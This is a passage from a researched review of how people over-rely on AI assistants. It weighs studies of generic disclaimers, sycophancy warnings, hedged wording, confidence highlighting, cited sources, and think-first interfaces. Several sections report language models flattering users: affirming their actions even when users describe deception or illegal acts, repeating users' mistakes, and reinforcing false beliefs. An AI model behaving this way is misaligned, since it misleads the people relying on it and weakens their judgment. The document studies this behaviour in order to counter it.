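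The clinicians deferred to the AI noticeably more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says that a clinician normally has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. A physician who reads the AI's answer first has no diagnosis of her own to check it against, however much she knows. In the Pakistani trials, physicians could consult the recommendation whenever they liked, so when they looked at it may have mattered as much as what they had learned.

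Expertise seems to protect people less when an AI overlooks something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Because this comparison includes unaided readings, it shows that the prompts made these specialists worse at finding those cancers. The study was small and deliberately included a high number of AI errors, but the result resembles the omission errors of Skitka's students, who had no professional expertise.

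Regular use of AI may also weaken the expertise that is supposed to catch its errors. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics had introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after. The researchers did not assign the software at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the decline. If the decline reflects a loss of skill, hospitals would have to maintain their physicians' ability to work without AI as well as teach them how AI fails.

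## Warnings that an AI can make mistakes or flatters its user

Most people who use an assistant see a one-line warning that stays the same, unlike the coloured light in the last Pakistani trial, which could change from one recommendation to the next. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format in products such as ChatGPT and Gemini as a short general warning at the bottom of the chat. This warning costs the maker almost nothing and is true of every assistant, but at best it makes users check more often.

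### The notice under the chat box

In a randomized trial published in 2026, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu had medical students use ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning with or without the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes." According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how the students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

Their review gives no sample size or effect size for this trial, so it is unclear how large an effect the trial could have missed. The trial also measured only whether students took the advice. They may have overlooked the notice, or read it and learned nothing new, since a medical student who uses ChatGPT has probably heard that it makes mistakes. A more prominent notice would help only if students had overlooked the original.

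Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. That conclusion rests on little evidence, since only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning or disclaimer. One is the trial with medical students, and another compared a disclaimer with two other interventions. In the third, Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before showing people false information that an AI had written. This lowered people's general trust in AI, but did not significantly reduce how much the false information influenced their reasoning.

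"Mixed" is a fair description of these results. The claim that general warnings are weaker than more targeted ones is less certain, because the review supports targeted information partly by citing experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, whose results it overstates. The review also omits some favourable evidence, including the 2021 experiment in which a spoken disclaimer led more people to say they would contact a doctor.

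Blanchard and colleagues add that the maker's advertising may work against a notice. A company that promotes its assistant as reliable encourages users to treat the answers as already checked. No study in the review tested whether users see a disclaimer as credible or manipulative.

### Detailed warnings and lower trust

If a single line is too vague, a longer explanation might work better. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 500 American adults recruited online. A comparison group of 116 saw only the usual notice. The other 384 first went through a set of cards, each about one risk of using language models. Each card named and explained the risk, showed an example conversation about health, and pointed out what was wrong with the model's response. After five seconds, participants were asked how important the information was and whether they already knew it.

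Some participants saw cards about general risks and others saw cards about risks specific to health, though the example conversations were about health in both cases. Some participants also saw cards explaining why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities.

Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The answers were unedited ChatGPT output. Finally, participants rated how much they trusted assistants for health information and how confident they were in deciding when to use one.

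Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.73 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the notice, a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks (*d* = −0.26). Explaining how models work had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use an assistant. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked what they had learned, participants often wrote that people should verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how. This is the problem Cranor identified, that people can understand a warning without learning what to do about it.

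Lower trust also affected some uses more than others. Participants who had seen the cards were less inclined to choose assistants over search engines for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis. For emotional companionship, participants preferred assistants to search engines whether or not they had seen the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value assistants for being available and not judging them, and notice those qualities more easily than the risks.

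### Who changes their mind

The effects also depended on what participants already knew about language models, which the researchers measured with two factual questions. Among participants who saw only the notice, those who did worst on the questions trusted assistants most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust more in this group than in others, which narrowed the gap. Compared with the notice alone, the cards raised confidence only among people who had done well on the questions.

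These comparisons are exploratory. Zhou and colleagues report ten tests of whether the cards worked differently for different people, and three were statistically significant. Only the result about knowledge and confidence (P = .001) would have remained significant under the strictest common correction for ten comparisons. Their measure of AI literacy is also rough, since it consists of two questions.

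Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would raise confidence, and they treat the lack of an increase as a shortcoming. But more confidence is desirable only if people are good at deciding when to use an assistant, and the participants who knew least were the most confident before any explanation. If the cards made those participants less confident, that may have been an improvement, but the researchers did not measure whether people's decisions were right.

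The experiment also did not measure whether people caught errors. Participants did not have to accept or reject an answer, look anything up or act on advice. The results show that several minutes of specific examples can change people's opinion of assistants immediately afterwards, but they don't show that people would check the next answer more carefully. They also can't show whether the standard notice itself lowers trust, because everyone in the comparison group saw it.

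Participants' comments suggest that the examples could help by showing how a bad answer can look acceptable. One person had thought some of the responses on the cards "were fine before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Such examples correct a more specific mistake than a card saying that bad answers exist. Others found the examples hard to believe. One complained that the assistant on the cards "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another thought paying for ChatGPT might explain the difference. If the examples are old or unusually bad, users can dismiss the warning along with them.

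### A reminder inside the reply

Users are more likely to see a reminder within an answer than one at the bottom of the screen. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested reminders within answers in a university course on databases in Canada. The 199 students who completed the assignment had access to a tutor based on GPT-4. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply by mentioning its limitations and asking the student to be careful. The model worded these disclaimers itself, for example, "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

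For the first problem, students had to decide which of five options were correct. They answered alone, then consulted the tutor and could change their answers. The tutor gave many of them poor explanations, so the assignment unintentionally tested how students handle wrong advice. After they used the tutor, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale.

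| | With disclaimers | Without disclaimers | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Options changed after using the tutor | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per message from the student | 26 | 22 | .03 |

This is the most favourable evidence for a general warning to AI users, because it comes from real coursework and the outcome is what students did. Students lost about a third as many marks with a disclaimer as without one, but neither the difference in scores nor the difference in changed answers is statistically significant at the usual level. Estimated from the published averages and spreads, the benefit is between zero and 0.18 marks. Bo and colleagues write in their abstract that disclaimers "may effectively mitigate" overreliance, but later state as fact that disclaimers improved performance.

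Even if the effect is real, it could have several causes. The students may have doubted the tutor more, or they may have been less willing to change an answer. That reluctance helped on this problem because the tutor was often wrong, but it would have lowered their marks if the tutor had been right. Or they may have given the tutor more details or questioned it more closely, which would fit their longer messages. The instruction to mention limitations may also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies, so the two groups may have received different advice as well as different endings.

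The students were unusual in that they were advanced in computer science, knew chatbots well, and started out fairly distrustful. On average, they rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7. None of them mentioned the disclaimers in their comments at the end. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may wear off over time.

The researchers also had some students read either the full instructions given to the tutor or a summary of its goals and restrictions before using it. This raised their expectations of how helpful the tutor would be, and they were more disappointed afterwards than students who had read an unrelated text. Neither version protected their scores. The restrictions covered what the tutor would refuse to do, such as give direct solutions, but did not identify the kinds of question it got wrong.

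Several students wanted someone else to be responsible for checking the tutor's information. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". In Skitka's flight simulation, participants who thought the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors. A disclaimer assigns that responsibility to users, but these students had some reason to disagree, since their course had provided the tutor.

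### Intending to check and checking

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found evidence in favour of warnings in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of an assistant answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about poor sleep and tiredness. For half of the participants, the screenshots also included a row of labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short message below the answer. The message said that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the individual, and recommended checking authoritative sources and, where appropriate, consulting professionals.

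People who saw these additions had a stronger intention to verify the answer (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also found the assistant slightly less trustworthy, but were about as willing to follow its advice as the other group. The additions did not make the answers harder to read or understand.

The increase in intention is hard to interpret because participants had just read a recommendation to check authoritative sources and consult professionals when they reported whether they intended to do so. Some may have been repeating what they had read.

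Yu and colleagues also recorded whether participants clicked an unobtrusive button below the questions, which opened a panel with information about sources. In the group that saw the additions, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others. The unadjusted difference would pass the usual significance test, but the first group included more people with a college education (30% against 14%). After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant (P = .07).

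The researchers describe opening the panel as a sign of curiosity. Participants could not use the panel to verify the answers, because it contained only a brief, neutral text and the source labels did not correspond to real sources. The researchers also point out that the answers contained no errors, so there were no mistakes to catch.

The additions did at least combine a warning with something to do, as Butler Snow's email did. If the labels had linked to real pages, some of the 42% might have read them. But users of a real assistant would have to spend time reading them, whereas these participants only had to press a button. Generic labels could also do harm in a real product, because a user who sees "authoritative source A" under a wrong answer may think someone has already checked it.

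People's intentions, clicks and opinions can change while they accept just as many errors. Only a few of the studies that tested general warnings on their own recorded what people did with wrong advice, and the classroom experiment is the most encouraging of those few.

### When the error agrees with the user

The classroom tutor did badly partly because of how students questioned it. They often asked whether a particular option was correct, and Bo and colleagues believe the tutor tended to agree. A student who asked about a wrong option they had chosen could therefore have it confirmed. Through this tendency to agree, called sycophancy, a user's mistaken beliefs can lead an AI to make errors.

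A warning about sycophancy is harder for users to follow than a warning about invented citations. A lawyer can remember to doubt all citations, but to guard against sycophancy she would have to be most suspicious when the assistant tells her she is right, even when she is.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

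People seem to have trouble noticing sycophancy. In a study reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants wrote about the assistant afterwards. They described it as objective or unbiased in 7% of comments when it was sycophantic and 8% when it was not. Participants were not asked about objectivity, so the result does not show what those who did not mention it thought.

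Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and their co-authors describe a "blindness to sycophantic AI" in a preprint quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. They warn that this blindness, together with people's preference for sycophantic assistants, may make people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants' ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between an ordinary assistant and two sycophantic versions of it, but participants felt less respected by a version designed to be objective. The ordinary assistant may already have been quite agreeable, leaving less of a difference for participants to notice. Either way, users had little reason to prefer the objective version, which would have challenged them.

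### Labelling an assistant as sycophantic

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell people about sycophancy they might otherwise miss. Each of the 2,610 participants had been in a personal dispute of a kind the researchers described, such as one about excluding someone. They discussed their dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to regard the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

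Some participants saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One version said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

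| Outcome | "This chatbot is AI" | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's moral qualities | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
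| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Telling participants that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect, presumably because they already knew. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered participants' opinion of the assistant, but did not significantly change how strongly they believed they were in the right, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

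Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings affect what people think of a sycophantic assistant but not its influence on them. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the paper's title implies. The warnings reduced the assistant's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. The researchers had decided before the experiment that 0.15 was the smallest meaningful effect, and their results don't rule out a reduction of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. The evidence on repairing the conflict is clearer, since the estimated effect of the stronger warning was almost exactly zero.

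Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic assistants produced in political discussions. Since two research groups have reported similar results, such warnings seem unlikely to protect users much.

No participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues talked to a non-sycophantic assistant, so the experiment cannot show how much sycophancy still influenced people despite the warnings. The researchers chose the kind of dispute in which earlier experiments had found that sycophancy influenced people.

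### Why a believed warning may not help

Even a user who takes the warning seriously and reasons perfectly would not be fully protected. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance she was right in an argument. An honest assistant would agree with her 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong, while a sycophantic one would always agree. If her assistant agrees and she assumes it is honest, she should raise her estimate to 86%.

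Now a banner tells her that the assistant may be sycophantic, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. This gives her reason to discount its agreement but not to ignore it, so when it agrees, she should raise her estimate only to 69%. The warning has removed about two thirds of the assistant's influence. But if the assistant is in fact sycophantic, its agreement is not evidence, and she should have stayed at 60%.

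In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a mathematical model to study a more extreme case, in which users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations. According to the essay *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, their simulated user could drift into false beliefs even when it knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and saw only true information. A simulation can show that perfect reasoning is not enough protection, but it cannot measure how often this happens to real people.

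The warnings seem to have protected participants in the banner experiment much less than the calculation predicts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have influenced people by making them feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change those feelings. Earlier research on flattery between people found that it can work even when its target recognises it as insincere.

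People may also have believed the warning but thought it applied to others. One participant who had read Zhou's cards wrote that "None of these are of large concern to me personally", but was worried about other users. A third explanation is that a warning makes users feel that they understand the system, and so more willing to rely on it.

The banners also did not tell people what to do. A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up, but a user who doubts the assistant's view of a quarrel with a friend has no record to check. She could ask someone who knows both sides, or describe the dispute to the assistant without revealing which side is hers, but none of the banners suggested either.

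### Teaching people to ask differently

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene tested instructions of this kind in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026). Their 60 participants, who were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by usefulness in four imaginary survival situations. In each, they made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final one. The researchers compared the results with experts' rankings.

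After two of the four tasks, all 60 participants watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. A second video taught 28 of them five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, including leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. Because both groups had received the warning, the experiment tested whether specific techniques add anything to it.

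Participants' mistakes often reappeared in GPT-4o's advice. Their first rankings included an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts had not chosen. For each additional wrong item in a participant's first ranking, the advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, and those whose errors GPT-4o repeated did worse at the end. Some of this may not be sycophancy, because GPT-4o could make the same mistakes as a participant independently. The paper reports no rankings that GPT-4o made without seeing a participant's choices.

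Training in the techniques did not reduce the share of participants' errors that GPT-4o repeated. It did make GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had. The odds of this fell by about three quarters relative to the change in the other group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). Participants' final rankings did not improve significantly.

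The abstract calls this a significant improvement in the AI's advice, which is too generous. If an item does not belong in the ranking, moving it from second place to fifth helps only a little. Before the training, the trained group's rankings of wrong items were also closer to GPT-4o's than the other group's were, so some of the later drop may have been a return to normal. With only 60 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

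Koyuturk and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have repeated participants' choices simply because language models are more likely to use words that are already in the conversation. A user who has learned to watch for flattery would probably look for praise or easy agreement, and might not suspect a neutral list that contains her own mistake.

The techniques still have an advantage over a banner, because a user who leaves her opinion out of the question doesn't have to recognise sycophancy when it occurs. She could make her own ranking first, as the participants did, but keep it to herself until the assistant has answered. That would give her something to compare with the advice, without giving the assistant a mistake to copy. She would have to be careful to leave out only her opinion, since the patients who left out symptoms gave their assistants less to work with and received worse advice.

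## Signals attached to a single answer

Leaving one's opinion out of a question helps only users who remember to do it. A signal attached to the answer, such as "I'm not sure" at the start of a doubtful answer or the coloured lights that the Pakistani physicians saw, appears when users need it, so they don't have to remember anything.

A signal can help users decide which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose two assistants each give 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and each flags 10 answers as doubtful. If the first mostly flags errors and the second flags answers at random, only the first assistant's flags are useful for this.

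| | Errors among the 10 flagged answers | Errors among the 90 other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that track error | 8 | 2 |
| Flags at random | 1 on average | 9 on average |

A user who checks only the flagged answers catches 8 errors with the first assistant and 1 with the second. Random flags could leave her worse off than no flags. If she used to check 30 answers at random, she caught 3 errors on average, but she catches only 1 if she now assumes unflagged answers are safe. The flags look the same on both assistants, so she would have to keep a record of her checks to find out whether hers are random.

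### What a model's confidence reveals

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, so researchers with access to those probabilities can see how strongly it favoured its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether this internal confidence is lower when the answer is wrong, and how well readers can infer it from the model's wording.

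The researchers used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o for trivia questions. On the multiple-choice questions, internal confidence was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters. On the trivia questions, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true".

They then showed people the models' answers with ordinary explanations but without the internal figures, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one scores 1. The first invented assistant would score about 0.89, counting ties as half.

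| Model | Internal confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The models' internal confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to their errors, and readers of the ordinary explanations did only slightly better than guessing.

For the last column, other participants saw explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of its internal confidence. The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when the wording was less certain. They also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating how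 sure the model was.

The researchers simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree. Nobody in the study used such an assistant. In the simulation, the gap between model and reader shrank by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. The researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels of wording to give good results on the same data, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be in use. For GPT-3.5, though, the average score across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, which was better than with ordinary explanations.

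Better judgments about the models did not lead to better decisions. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Across those experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the people who took lessons on GPT-3.5's errors, they often could not improve on an answer they doubted.

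It is unclear why the models' explanations conveyed so little of their internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, because makers adjust models to produce the responses that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility is that a model that has already produced an answer generates whatever explanation fits it best, even if its internal confidence in that answer was low. A maker could also ask the model to state its confidence directly, but the paper cites evidence that this is less accurate than reading the internal probabilities. All of this evidence concerns models that makers have since replaced.

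### "I'm not sure" in medical answers

Unlike that study, *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertain wording on people who could look things up. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses so that four were right and four were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

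| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge made more difference. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with hedged answers 14 percentage points less often than with unhedged ones, compared with 6 points less often for people who saw first-person hedges.

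Much of the overreliance remained. When a wrong answer began with a first-person hedge, participants still accepted it about half the time and were right in only 52% of cases. People without the AI were right 65% of the time on the same four questions.

The hedges led people to verify more. Participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can lead to checking, although the searches were self-reported. But access to the AI reduced checking much more than the hedges increased it. People without the AI searched 93% of the time, compared with 19% for those who saw its answers without hedges. The group without the AI was also faster.

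The researchers placed the hedges at random to compare reactions to the same answer with and without one. Their AI therefore resembled the second invented assistant. Random hedges raised accuracy here because half of the answers were wrong, so extra doubt helped on average.

Randomly placed hedges would do harm with a better AI. In the study, a first-person hedge raised accuracy by an estimated 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, random first-person hedges would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why hedges have to depend on whether the answer is wrong, since a hedge that appeared only on wrong answers would help however good the AI was.

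The hedges that models produce on their own may not meet this condition. Kim and colleagues cite Mielke and colleagues, who found that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt were a poor guide to whether their answers were correct.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A source lets the user check an answer, but having a source does not mean that the answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of sources from that of explanations. They had 308 people answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet.

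| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But when a wrong answer came with both an explanation and sources, as it often does in AI search, people accepted it almost as often as when it came with neither.

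Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link. People opened links about as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong, so they apparently had little sense of which answers needed checking. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link still accepted its answer most of the time, but they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

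The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants were more confident in their answers when sources were present, so an assistant that cites a page that doesn't support its answer could do harm. Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. The physicians who resisted wrong advice less often when it carried a citation may have reacted the same way.

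Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave participants an accidental signal of error. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so in this small set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. Participants accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The difference is significant, but it is based on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

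Participants could notice the contradiction about Brazil without outside knowledge, yet most people accepted answers of this kind. Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight such inconsistencies. That would catch only some errors, since nine of the 12 wrong explanations were consistent.

In a smaller study for the same paper, 16 people used the real ChatGPT and then tried each question again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same final answer. Checking sources was more useful. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square, and discovered only by reading a source that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size.

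### Highlighted words and missing answers

An assistant could highlight the doubtful words in a long answer, since a hedge at the start doesn't show which part is doubtful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlighting with two other changes to GPT-4o's advice. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice that was randomly good or bad, and answered again.

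One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify it. The third group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. The fourth group saw reasoning that led to an answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

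| Version of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| Answer left to the user | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and the missing answer both significantly reduced overreliance. Both may also have led people to reject good advice more often, but those increases were not significant. With highlighting, people followed wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and rejected good advice 14 percentage points more often. If these estimates are right, highlighting would do more harm than good for any assistant whose advice was right more than about 56% of the time.

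Highlighting may have failed to direct doubt because a word can be improbable even when the claim it expresses isn't doubtful. A model that could equally well write "large", "big" or "sizeable" might give each a probability of a third, so whichever one it used would turn red, even if the model gave the fact itself a high probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson point to earlier work in which the likelihood that a user would need to edit a word was a better guide. Participants also didn't know how the software chose the words to highlight.

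The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of following good advice to following bad advice (from 1.17 to 1.62). This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it could not show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which contained everything they needed to check the advice. But this was one of many comparisons, its P value was .04, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean task. The result is too weak to show that a fixed reminder works better than a signal that tracks error, and the experiment did not test such a signal.

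In the bean task, people who had to do the final calculation themselves were less likely to use the advice at all. The share who moved their estimate towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Some may have decided that the advice wasn't useful enough to justify doing the calculation.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had made the right choice. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly, though among the individual groups this difference was significant only for people who saw highlighting. In the disclaimer group, though, following bad advice raised confidence less than following good advice did.

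### Interfaces that make people think first

Everyone in that experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which may itself have reduced overreliance. Designers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, an interface feature that makes people reason about a decision before they accept a recommendation. Delaying the advice is another example.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that the researchers recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk. A milder method gives only part of an explanation, so the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced overreliance in two studies, one on finding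 the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people).

Unlike hedges and highlighting, forcing people to think can work even if the model cannot detect which of its answers are wrong. But users have to make the effort for every answer, including the many that are right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more than people who dislike it, who may be the most inclined to accept an answer without checking.

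Most users would probably switch such a feature off if they could. Communications of the ACM describes an analysis of more than 100 studies by Louise David and colleagues, who found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A maker could reduce the burden by asking users to think first only when the model's internal confidence was low. The first invented assistant would then interrupt users on 10 of every 100 answers instead of all 100. None of these experiments tested that combination.

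### Useful signals and popular assistants

Makers have a commercial reason to avoid signals of doubt, even useful ones. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the AI again than those who saw no hedges (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). In the experiment with LSAT questions and beans, all three changes made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

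Those ratings don't show that users would dislike an accurate signal. The medical hedges appeared on half of the answers, whether or not the answers were right, and the highlighted words were often just one way of phrasing something. Users might value a warning more if it usually helped them avoid a mistake. But a maker who judged an assistant only by users' immediate ratings could easily remove a hedge that protected users.

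As errors become rarer, a larger share of even an accurate signal's flags will be false alarms. The first invented assistant flagged 8 of its 10 errors and 2 of its 90 right answers, so 80% of its flags were correct. If a better version made 1 error in 100 answers but flagged the same shares of right and wrong answers, about 27% of its flags would be correct. At 1 error in 1,000 answers, the figure would be about 3%.

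At 27%, a flagged answer would still be far more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one, and a quick check would be well worth it. But the user would usually find nothing wrong and might start to ignore the flags. Bo, Wan and Anderson raise this danger, known as alarm fatigue, for their own disclaimer. Their participants saw advice on only four questions, and those in the two experiments by Kim's teams answered eight. These are too few to show whether people would still pay attention to the signals after months of use.

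## Legal duties to inform users, and who answers for the error

Expressions of doubt can make an assistant less popular, so its maker may leave them out unless the law requires them. European law now requires several kinds of disclosure about AI systems. Courts and tribunals have to decide who is liable for the loss when a user accepts a wrong answer.

### Two reasons to inform users

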